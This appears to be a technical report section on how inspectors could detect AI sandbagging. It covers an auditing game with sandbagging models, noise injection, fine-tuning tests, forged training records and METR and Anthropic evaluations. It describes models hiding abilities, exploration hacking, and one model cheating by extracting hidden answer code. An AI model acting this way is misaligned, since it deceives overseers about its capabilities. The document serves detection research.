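An honest model called Yew shows why the inspector should recheck the compute first. For the experiment described below, Taylor and colleagues made Yew by copying Llama 3.1 8B and inserting layers that pass their input on unchanged. These layers raised the parameter count without adding any ability. The testers expected more of a larger model and put the probability that Yew was sandbagging at 95%, although they had the original Llama 3.1 8B for comparison. An inspector who entered the inflated parameter count in the 6ND formula would also expect too much of the model. With access to the weights, the inspector could find such layers by removing layers and checking whether the output changes.

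The inspector should also repeat the test on some reference models under matched conditions. The gap will shrink or disappear if it came from a wrong compute figure or a mismatched test, but it will remain if the submission is sandbagged or hardened.

Next, the inspector can ask the submitter for a written explanation, preferably before revealing which tests will follow. The explanation is useful because it can be tested. If a software fault spoiled the second month of training, the loss curve should show a problem in that month. If the developer's methods are old, its earlier models should fall short by a similar factor. A dishonest submitter can give the same explanations, so the inspector should give them little weight until other evidence supports them.

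### An auditing game with five models

The closest experiment to this stage of an inspection is an auditing game published in December 2025 by Taylor and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. A blue team of similar size had to work out which ones, and on which of five tests. The tests covered reasoning puzzles, programming, graduate-level science, hacking exercises and noughts and crosses. The blue team had the weights and the test transcripts, but did not know how the red team had made the models.

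The red team trained both sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model. Cedar imitated it on most tests, but Oak did so only on the hacking exercises. To mislead the blue team, the red team also gave Oak and two of the honest models odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It read transcripts, tried many prompts, and used linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. In the second phase, it had 80 more hours and could fine-tune the models. Its judgment counted as correct if it assigned a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to a sandbagging model or at most 50% to an honest one.

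| Model | What it was | Probability of sandbagging, phase one | Probability of sandbagging, phase two | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on most tests | 25% | 96% | Correct |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking only | 93% | 49% | Wrong |
| Baobab | Honest, with odd habits | 92% | 92% | Wrong |
| Maple | Honest, with odd habits | 91% | 49% | Correct |
| Yew | Honest, with padded layers | 95% | 95% | Wrong |

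The blue team classified one model of five correctly without training access and two of five with it. In the first phase it suspected every model except Cedar, and wrote that Cedar was the only one fit to deploy. (Taylor and colleagues think the scoring rule made its stated probabilities more extreme.)

Much of the blue team's error came from prompting. The blue team looked for prompts that raised a model's score by a surprising amount, but honest models often gained as much from them as sandbagging models did, even from irrelevant text such as Bible verses. Cedar gained less than the honest Llama model used for comparison. The deception probes pointed to Cedar, but they also reacted to the double negatives in Baobab and Oak, and the blue team did not trust the probes enough to act on them.

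In the second phase, the blue team fine-tuned every model except Yew, which it had no time to train. It trained each model repeatedly on one transcript of a stronger model solving a test task correctly, tested it during training and kept the best result. This restored Cedar's full performance. The blue team ran out of time to try the method on Oak's hacking exercises. It trained Oak on other tasks instead, saw no improvement in hacking, and dropped its correct suspicion of Oak. When the researchers later tried the method on the hacking exercises, Oak improved by 35 percentage points.

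Honest models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on graduate-level science, and the Llama comparison model gained 10 on a set of reasoning puzzles. In noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100%, because the opponent always replied the same way and a model could win by copying the demonstration.

### What a rise after fine-tuning proves

A higher score after fine-tuning could support the conclusion that the model can now do the task, and also that somebody had concealed its ability to do it. The score directly establishes the first conclusion, unless the model has just memorised the answers. A treaty body may need only that first conclusion to apply a limit on capability.

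The second conclusion needs a comparison with honest models. Baobab, an honest model, rose from about 50% to 60% on a four-option test after a single example. After correcting for guessing, and at the slope of 0.789 logits per tenfold increase in compute, that gain is equivalent to about five times as much training compute. The inspector should give several reference models the same demonstrations and training, and measure how far the submission's gain exceeds theirs.

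An unusually large gain from fine-tuning can overstate how much the submitter hid. The red team's password raised Oak's hacking score by only 13 points, while fine-tuning raised it by 35. Subtracting the 10 points that honest models gained on other tests still leaves 25, nearly twice the gain from the password. The demonstration presumably also helped Oak with skills it was not concealing, such as using the tools.

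Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and suggest prioritising thorough elicitation. The AI Security Institute adds that detection still matters, partly because sandbagging could signal other deceptive behaviour. Detection also matters to an inspector because a submitter that has concealed one ability may have concealed others.

### Noise injection

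Fine-tuning requires correct demonstrations, and for some tasks the inspector will have none. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that does not need them. The inspector adds small random numbers to the model's parameters and checks whether its score rises. This noise should make an honest model worse, but it may raise a sandbagging model's score by disrupting the concealment before it damages the underlying ability.

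They tried 100 noise strengths with each of five random patterns, which comes to about 500 runs of each test. From the results they calculated an improvement ratio:

φ = m / b

Here b is the model's score without noise and m is its best score with noise. A ratio of 1 means noise never raised the score. The table gives some of the results.

| Model and test | How the model came to underperform | Ratio when performing normally | Ratio when sandbagging |
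|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, hazardous knowledge | Instructions in the prompt | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Mistral 7B, hazardous knowledge | Instructions in the prompt | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| Phi-3 Medium, school science | Instructions in the prompt | 1.03 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek 7B, school mathematics | Password lock | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| Mistral Large, school mathematics | Incentive described in a document | 1.08 | 1.52 |

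While looking for the test in the Mistral Large experiment, the model found a note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well, though nobody told it to fail. It solved two-thirds of 30 problems, and with some noise patterns it solved all of them. A simple classifier given only the ratios identified sandbagging with 96% accuracy, including in models it had not seen.

The largest ratios probably overstate how well the method works. For Phi-3 Medium's score to improve tenfold, it must have started below about 10%, while guessing among four options would give about 25%. The model had been instructed to answer incorrectly, so noise that only made it ignore that instruction and guess would already have multiplied its score by 2.5 or more.

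Taylor and colleagues later tried a version of the method on Cedar and Oak. The ratio of best score to starting score averaged 1.094 on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018) but is of little use for judging a single model. A model that started at 45% would reach about 49% with the first ratio and 47% with the second, and sampling error on a 1,000-question test is about 1.6 points. Cedar improved by up to a quarter on some tests, but it often improved nearly as much after the researchers unlocked it with its password.

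Tice and colleagues argued that the signal was distinctive enough to use without honest models for comparison. The later results count against that, at least for models that imitate a real weaker model. An inspector can still try noise injection, because any improvement demonstrates ability, but can conclude little from a lack of improvement. Noise can't uncover an ability that a hardened submission has actually lost.

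### How little training a latent ability needs

An ability already present in a model should take less training to bring out than a new one takes to learn. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) found that a small set of good demonstrations restored the hidden performance of password-locked models, and that the choice of password made very little difference. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning worked better than prompting, and that steering the model's internal activity was ineffective.

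Models that were not trained to hide their abilities also have latent ones. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that, in such models, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half the performance gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training a few thousand to a few tens of thousands closed 95% of it. A quick rise in performance during fine-tuning therefore shows that the ability was easy to elicit, and an inspector would see the same rise if an honest developer had done little post-training.

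Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, give a way to measure the difference between releasing an ability and teaching one. The tester feeds the model n examples one at a time, and records its loss on each answer before training on it. Excess description length (EDL) is the sum of the amounts by which these losses exceed the final model's loss on new examples:

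EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i before the model trains on it, and L is the final loss on new examples. When the losses are in bits, EDL estimates how many bits of generally useful information the model absorbed.

Suppose two models start with a loss of 2 bits per answer and finish at 0.2 after 100 examples (invented figures). One drops to 0.2 after three examples, so its EDL is 3 × 1.8 = 5.4 bits. The other improves steadily over all 100, so its EDL is about 90 bits. Their starting and final scores match, but the first model probably had the ability already. *Bits That Count*, which tests the measure on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension, found that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level.

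The inspector would need to use the same examples and training settings for every model, because EDL depends on both. It should also count only the loss on the answer itself. As Donoway and colleagues explain, a model often improves quickly at first because it is learning the answer format, and a tester could mistake this early improvement for a hidden ability.

Limiting how much of the model can change may sharpen the comparison. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five models to behave badly only in certain circumstances, for example by leaving out safety warnings, and paired each with an honest counterpart. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to tell them apart, but fine-tuning 5% of the parameters on examples of the bad behaviour succeeded, because the model that already had the behaviour picked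 it up faster. Training too large a share of the parameters removed this difference because every model then learned the behaviour.

An inspector should therefore first train a copy of the submission lightly and record how quickly its score rises, then use heavier training to find the highest score it can reach. Kane and colleagues studied tendencies that any of the models could have displayed, and did not test hidden abilities or run a realistic audit. Their method also needs suitable honest models, or unrelated behaviours, for comparison.

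### Resistance through lack of exploration

For open-ended work such as research, an inspector may have no correct demonstrations to train the model on and have to use reinforcement learning instead. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model could defeat this by exploration hacking, failing so consistently that there are no successes to reward.

Suppose a model that is hiding its ability succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. If the inspector samples 64 attempts on each of 100 tasks, there is a 53% chance that none succeeds. Training then has no successes to reward, and the training curve stays flat. An honest weak model would produce the same curve, so a flat curve doesn't distinguish the two. The inspector could make successes common enough to reward by starting some attempts from a partly completed solution, much as van Adrichem and colleagues did with hints.

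Taylor and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model performs well on tasks it recognises as training and keeps sandbagging on the rest. It is still unclear whether models can do either reliably. The inspector can guard against this selective sandbagging by holding back tasks that look unlike the ones used in training.

### When fine-tuning cannot tell

Suppose three submitted models all score no better than chance on virology. The first was never trained on the subject. The second was, but the submitter erased the knowledge and made it hard to relearn. The third still has the knowledge, but the submitter locked it in a way that fine-tuning doesn't undo. After fine-tuning on a thousand virology examples, all three might improve by the same few points, so their scores would not tell them apart. The EDL would not either, because it measures learning, and all three learn slowly.

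The inspector could train the submission on virology and check whether it learns much more slowly than honestly submitted models that also lack the subject, or loses its other abilities in the process. Either result would suggest that somebody has probably hardened it against further training. But a model that never learned virology can also be slow to pick it up, as O'Brien and colleagues showed with models trained on filtered data. Developers also harden models for safety, so hardening is not evidence of deception.

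The auditing game left this case out, because its rules did not let an honest model score more than five percentage points below the model the red team had built it from. Taylor and colleagues say they needed this rule because nobody can reliably verify that a model has genuinely lost an ability. A real inspector would have to assess the models that the rule excluded.

If the submitted model has truly lost the ability, more testing cannot show whether the submitter kept a stronger version. The inspector needs to know how the submitter made the model to determine that.

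### Training records and how to forge them

Another rule of the auditing game barred the blue team from trying to identify the original models, because comparing them with the altered versions would have revealed any loss of performance. An inspector could make that comparison using training records, which include the loss at each step, the training data in the order it was used, internal test results, and checkpoints from every stage.

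If the training run went badly, the checkpoints should be weak throughout, or stop improving when the reported fault occurred. If the submitter locked or erased an ability after pre-training, an earlier checkpoint should score near the forecast and a later one much lower. If the submitter filtered the training data from the start, no checkpoint will have the ability, but the data will show why. The inspector could also fine-tune an early checkpoint, which the submitter may not have hardened.

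A submitter can easily invent a loss curve, but a chain of checkpoints is much harder to fake because training from one checkpoint on the recorded data should produce the next. An inspector can check this using Scher and Thiergart's idea of re-running declared work. Suppose a run of 25 million chip-hours left 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints. Re-running the stretch between two of them takes 25,000 chip-hours, so re-running 20 random stretches takes 500,000, or 2% of the original run. If the submitter forged 10% of the stretches, the inspector has an 88% chance of picking at least one forged stretch.

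If the submitter altered only one stretch, that chance is 2%. Since a submitter can add a lock in a short final stage, the inspector should always re-run the last stages and choose the others at random. The re-run won't match the original exactly, because chips can round numbers differently from one run to the next. The inspector therefore has to allow small differences, and a forger could try to hide changes within them.

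It helps if the developer gives the inspector a cryptographic fingerprint of each checkpoint during training. The fingerprint is a short string calculated from the checkpoint file, and it reveals nothing useful about the file's contents. The developer could not later substitute another checkpoint without changing the fingerprint, so it would have to plan any deception before it knew how the inspection would go.

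A submitter could still deliberately train a model badly and hand over authentic records of the run. As with a filtered model, the submitter would need a second full run for the version it means to keep, and the chip accounts offer the best chance of finding that run.

Honest developers may also fail to produce good records. They may refuse to show checkpoints because they reveal commercial secrets, or delete old ones to save space. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 400-billion-parameter model take up about 800 gigabytes, so 1,000 checkpoints need about 800 terabytes. Storing the data needed to resume training would multiply that. Missing records are therefore weak evidence of concealment unless the agreement required developers to keep them.

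### Comparing the submission with the version in use

The most intrusive step is to examine the model that the submitter's own staff or customers use. A matching fingerprint shows that its weights are the same as the submitted model's, but it doesn't rule out a password lock, because the submitter's software may add the password to every prompt. So the inspector needs to run its tests through the submitter's normal system, or examine a sample of real prompts and answers.

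How the submitter uses the model can also help distinguish concealment from a poor training run. A submitter that runs a supposedly weak model on thousands of chips when anyone can download a better one should be able to explain why. But a state could hide its best version, so finding only the weak version in use doesn't rule out concealment.

The table gives the most likely result of each step. A model that an honest developer hardened for safety could also produce the test results in the last column.

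| Step | Honest weak model | Sandbagged model | Hardened model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recheck compute and elicitation | Gap may shrink or disappear | Gap remains | Gap remains |
| Ask for an explanation | Later evidence supports it | Plausible, but checkpoints contradict it | Plausible, but checkpoints may contradict it |
| Fine-tune on a few demonstrations | Usually a gain like that of reference models | Usually a large, fast gain | Little gain, or damage to other abilities |
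| Inject noise | Score falls or rises slightly | Score sometimes rises | Probably no useful rise |
| Examine records and checkpoints | Weak throughout, or stalled at the reported fault | Strong, then a late drop | Strong, then a late drop; weak throughout if the data was filtered |
| Compare with the version in use | Same weights, same scores | Same weights, higher scores in normal use | Different weights, higher scores |

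### If doubt remains

If the inspector finishes these steps and still can't tell concealment from a poor training run, or if the submitter refuses some of them, the treaty body still has to decide how to treat the model. It could presume that the model has the capability its training compute predicts until the submitter shows otherwise.

The main argument for this presumption is that the submitter has the evidence. It knows how the run went and can open its records, while the inspector can only test what it receives. The presumption also removes much of the incentive to sandbag, since a model that looks weak without explanation gets the same restrictions as a strong one, and it requires no finding of bad faith. The cap on training runs that Scher and colleagues propose is similar in that it restricts compute without waiting to see what a model can do.

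However, the forecast describes a typical honest model, and any honest model that gets flagged is by definition well below typical, so the presumption of concealment will be wrong about all of them. It would harm inexperienced developers most, because they are more likely to have bad runs and less likely to have kept good records. If it were applied to performance on single subjects, it would penalise developers who filtered dangerous material out of their training data. It also gives submitters another reason to under-declare their compute, so it is only as reliable as the chip records used to check those declarations.

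A more moderate rule would lower the presumed capability as the submitter verifies its explanations. Suppose the forecast is 70% and the elicited performance is 36%, which is a compute-equivalent shortfall of a factor of about 60. If the records show that old methods account for a factor of four, the forecast falls to about 59%. The treaty body would then treat the model as if it scored 59%, with a factor of 15 still unexplained.

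The presumption should cover the training run as well as the submitted file, because restricting the weak copy achieves nothing if the submitter kept a stronger version. The treaty body could require the submitter to secure every checkpoint from the run, and could withhold approval for a larger run until the submitter explains the shortfall. An honest submitter could accept these measures more easily than an accusation, and could end them by opening its records or letting the inspector repeat part of the training.

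## What an on-trend result shows

At a 1% false-alarm rate, almost every honest submission passes the check, but so do about three-quarters of the models suppressed tenfold. When a new model scores about as well as expected from its training compute and its predecessors, AI companies and outside testers already count that as evidence that it is not sandbagging.

(The probabilities and conversions below are this section's own arithmetic, unless it names a source for them.)

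### How METR uses the trend

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests leading AI models for dangerous capabilities. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it introduced an assurance checklist to have the developer confirm things that an outside tester cannot easily see. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. An automated review of GPT-5's written reasoning also helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

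METR explicitly referred to training compute in its next evaluation of this kind, of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It estimated the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, and METR described the improvement as on-trend.

METR's trend relates time horizons to dates, not to compute. OpenAI made the comparison with compute. It told METR that the measured capabilities fitted the increase in effective training compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms), and that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities. METR states that it assumed these assurances were true and did not verify them.

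METR then considered whether the model could have sandbagged. It checked 81 transcripts of the model's reasoning, using an automated monitor and human reviewers, and found no sign that the model had considered underperforming. It gave more weight to the on-trend result than to this check, because the result matched OpenAI's expectations from scaling laws, other benchmark scores and METR's own impressions of the model. METR still called its evidence weak and said it was less confident than it would like to be.

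A trend comparison like this can miss a substantial shortfall. The 95% interval for the time horizon ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR compares its results with two trends, in which horizons double every four months or every seven, so the interval covers 9 months of progress on the faster trend and 16 on the slower one. Comparisons between models are more precise, because METR tests them on largely the same tasks and the errors in their estimated horizons tend to be correlated. But a model held back by a few months' progress would probably still look normal.

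A trend comparison can fail completely when a model cheats on the tests, as METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows. On METR's usual test set-up, the model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

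| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of 18 to 32 months at the same two rates of progress. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, and concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. That may well be right, but this argument uses the trend in place of part of the measurement, so it cannot reveal a model that has departed from the trend.

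A dishonest submitter could also exploit METR's standard scoring method, which counts cheating attempts as failures. If the submitter trained a model to cheat on tasks it could have solved honestly, the tester would underestimate the model.

### Anthropic's arguments against sandbagging

Anthropic (2025) used the trend differently in a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage the company or other organisations. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, and gave three reasons to doubt that the model was hiding greater ability.

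Anthropic had trained Opus 4 hard for better and more reliable performance, which should make sandbagging difficult. Sandbagging would also serve few strategic purposes, because an unreliable model gets less use and fewer opportunities to do harm. Opus 4 also fitted a "general trend of gradually improving, but still highly limited, reliability". If it were hiding high reliability, models would have had to move quickly from real unreliability to being highly reliable and both able and inclined to hide it. Anthropic added that it would worry somewhat more if it had not already deployed similar models of similar scale.

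METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) questioned the first two reasons. If the training had concentrated on short tasks, it might not have made sandbagging on long ones much harder. A model with bad intentions might also have good reasons to look weak, for example to mislead researchers about longer-term trends while it waited for a better opportunity. METR asked only how much weight the third reason carried compared with the test results. It rated all these objections as minor and agreed that Opus 4 was unreliable on highly complex tasks.

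The objection about misleading researchers also affects the third reason, because several successive sandbagging models would lower the trend itself.

METR also examined the compute comparison behind Anthropic's case. Anthropic had estimated the increase in effective compute from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4, but removed the figure from the public report. It later gave METR more detail about how it had made the estimate, and told METR whether Opus 4's final score on a programming benchmark matched a forecast from early in reinforcement learning. METR could not directly verify the compute estimates.

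Anthropic's pilot report includes a condition similar to the flag described in earlier sections. Its conclusions cover a later model only if that model's apparent capabilities are not dramatically lower than its scale, training method and earlier performance would suggest. The report gives no numerical threshold for this condition. If performance on risky tasks peaked early in fine-tuning and then slowly declined without a clear explanation, Anthropic would probably investigate sandbagging. The report also may not apply to a new model whose pre-training gains are equivalent to at least a fivefold increase in compute, which limits how far the trend argument extends.

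Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), which is mainly about Claude Opus 4.6, keeps both conditions. Its direct argument against sandbagging on capability tests relies more on training. Anthropic had trained the model to do well on mathematics and software tasks like those in the tests, which made it unlikely that the model could sandbag on them. Anthropic found sandbagging harder to rule out on tests of the model's ability to commit sabotage, but still considered it unlikely.

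The same report mentions that scores on two tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons fell modestly during training, for unexplained reasons. Anthropic says it does not believe sandbagging caused the declines. A foreign inspector who found the same pattern in a submission's checkpoints would have less reason to accept that judgment.

### When the developer is the suspect

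OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to find out what their own models could do, and METR was mainly worried that a model might mislead everyone. In a treaty inspection, the developer may be trying to mislead the tester, which makes Anthropic's reasons for doubting sandbagging much weaker. The developer can train the model to fail instead of to succeed, and it has a motive to do so because a weak result may exempt the model from restrictions. The developer may also have supplied the compute figure and the earlier models that make the result look normal.

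Anthropic's 2026 report notes that a model has a clearer reason to hide an inclination to commit sabotage than to hide skill at virology. But under a treaty that limits virology capabilities, the state that owns the model has a strong reason to hide that skill, whether or not the model does.

Developer assurances are also much weaker evidence in an inspection. METR used a checklist to ask Anthropic whether any training had silently reduced a relevant capability. A dishonest submitter would say no. METR tried to test Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it had done only one interview by the time of its review. It found no substantial inconsistencies.

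Anthropic first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on how the model wrote out its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. METR learned of the mistake because Anthropic looked for it and reported it, which an inspector can't expect a hostile submitter to do.

Cooperative testing is expanding. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR gained access to the companies' most capable internal models and some unpublished information. An inspector would benefit from similar access, but would need independent evidence for much of what the submitter said. Even in its cooperative evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR needed OpenAI's approval for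 its post, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### How much a pass changes the probability

Bayes' rule gives the probability of concealment after a pass:

P(concealment | pass) = prior × (1 − power) / [prior × (1 − power) + (1 − prior) × (1 − false-alarm rate)]

Take the earlier example, with a 5% prior, tenfold suppression and the 1% threshold, which flags 23% of the suppressed models. The probability of concealment after a pass is

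(0.05 × 0.77) / (0.05 × 0.77 + 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 3.9%

The pass lowers the probability of suppression only from 5% to 3.9%. A suppressed model is about 78% as likely to pass as an honest one, so a pass is weak evidence that a model is honest. A flag is much stronger evidence of suppression, because a suppressed model is 23 times as likely as an honest one to be flagged. An inspector who starts with a 50% prior would still put the probability of suppression at about 44% after a pass.

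The value of a pass depends on how much suppression the inspector is looking for and how widely honest models scatter around the trend. The table uses the same 5% prior and 1% threshold.

| Spread of honest models (orders of magnitude) | Where the figure comes from | After a pass, if suppression is tenfold | After a pass, if suppression is hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | All the errors combined earlier | 4.5% | 2.6% |
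| 0.63 | Variation between one developer's models | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| 0.30 | Invented figure for a developer with a stable recipe | 0.8% | Below 0.1% |

A pass is therefore useful evidence against very heavy suppression, but it is useful against milder suppression only if the spread is small. A more sensitive threshold also makes a pass stronger evidence. With a 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.63 spread, a pass lowers the probability of tenfold suppression to 2.8%.

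The inspector can learn more from the size of the shortfall than from the pass alone. If the submission scores at the forecast, the probability of tenfold suppression falls from 5% to about 1.5%. If it falls short by a factor of ten, it still passes because the flagging threshold is a factor of 29, but the probability rises to about 16%. Only the first score is on-trend, and a report that recorded both simply as passes would hide the difference.

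### Passing on purpose

These probabilities apply to a submitter who suppresses the model's performance by a fixed factor without first checking whether it will pass. A submitter who knows the threshold can test the model beforehand and adjust the suppression to stay just within it. If such a submitter always passes, a pass is no longer evidence of honesty, and with a 5% prior, the probability of concealment stays at about 5%.

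A submitter may be able to hide a substantial part of a model's ability and still get an on-trend result. If the model is among the most efficient tenth, its owner can suppress it at least 6.4-fold before its performance drops to the forecast for a typical honestly submitted model.

Testing the model's behaviour more closely may not reveal this. Models trained to resemble weaker ones have defeated black-box detection, as in the auditing game described earlier. In Anthropic's 2026 report, the company's automated audits identified unusual behaviour in 7 of 10 cases. One of the cases they missed was a model told to underperform passively at research. Anthropic says this behaviour could be confused with ordinary weakness.

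### Making a pass worth more

Verifying the training compute matters most, because a false figure changes the forecast. If a submitter declares a tenth of the true compute, the largest performance shortfall it can hide in an average model without being flagged rises from the equivalent of a 29-fold cut in compute to a 290-fold cut. If chip records establish the compute to within a factor of two, under-declaring can raise that limit only to about 58-fold.

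A narrower spread also lowers the limit. For a developer with a stable recipe and a spread of 0.3 orders of magnitude, the limit drops to a factor of about 5, provided the inspector can trust the earlier models used to estimate that spread.

Undisclosed tests make it harder for the submitter to aim for the threshold. Suppose the submitter's error in predicting the model's position relative to the threshold has a standard deviation of 0.3 orders of magnitude (another invented figure). To keep the risk of a flag at 5%, the submitter needs a safety margin of about 0.49 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 3.1. With an average model, the submitter could then hide a factor of about 9 instead of 29. Undisclosed tests offer less protection if the submitter trains the model to imitate a weaker one across many subjects, because its scores may then look plausible even on unfamiliar questions.

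The inspector should also set the forecast and the scoring rules before it sees any results. METR recommended that Anthropic make more advance predictions of its models' performance, to calibrate expectations and expose surprises. Setting the rules in advance would have been especially useful for GPT-5.6 Sol, because its three estimates differed so widely that a tester could have chosen the one closest to the trend. The inspector could also agree beforehand to respond to cheating by repairing the faulty tasks and rerunning them before deciding whether the model passes.
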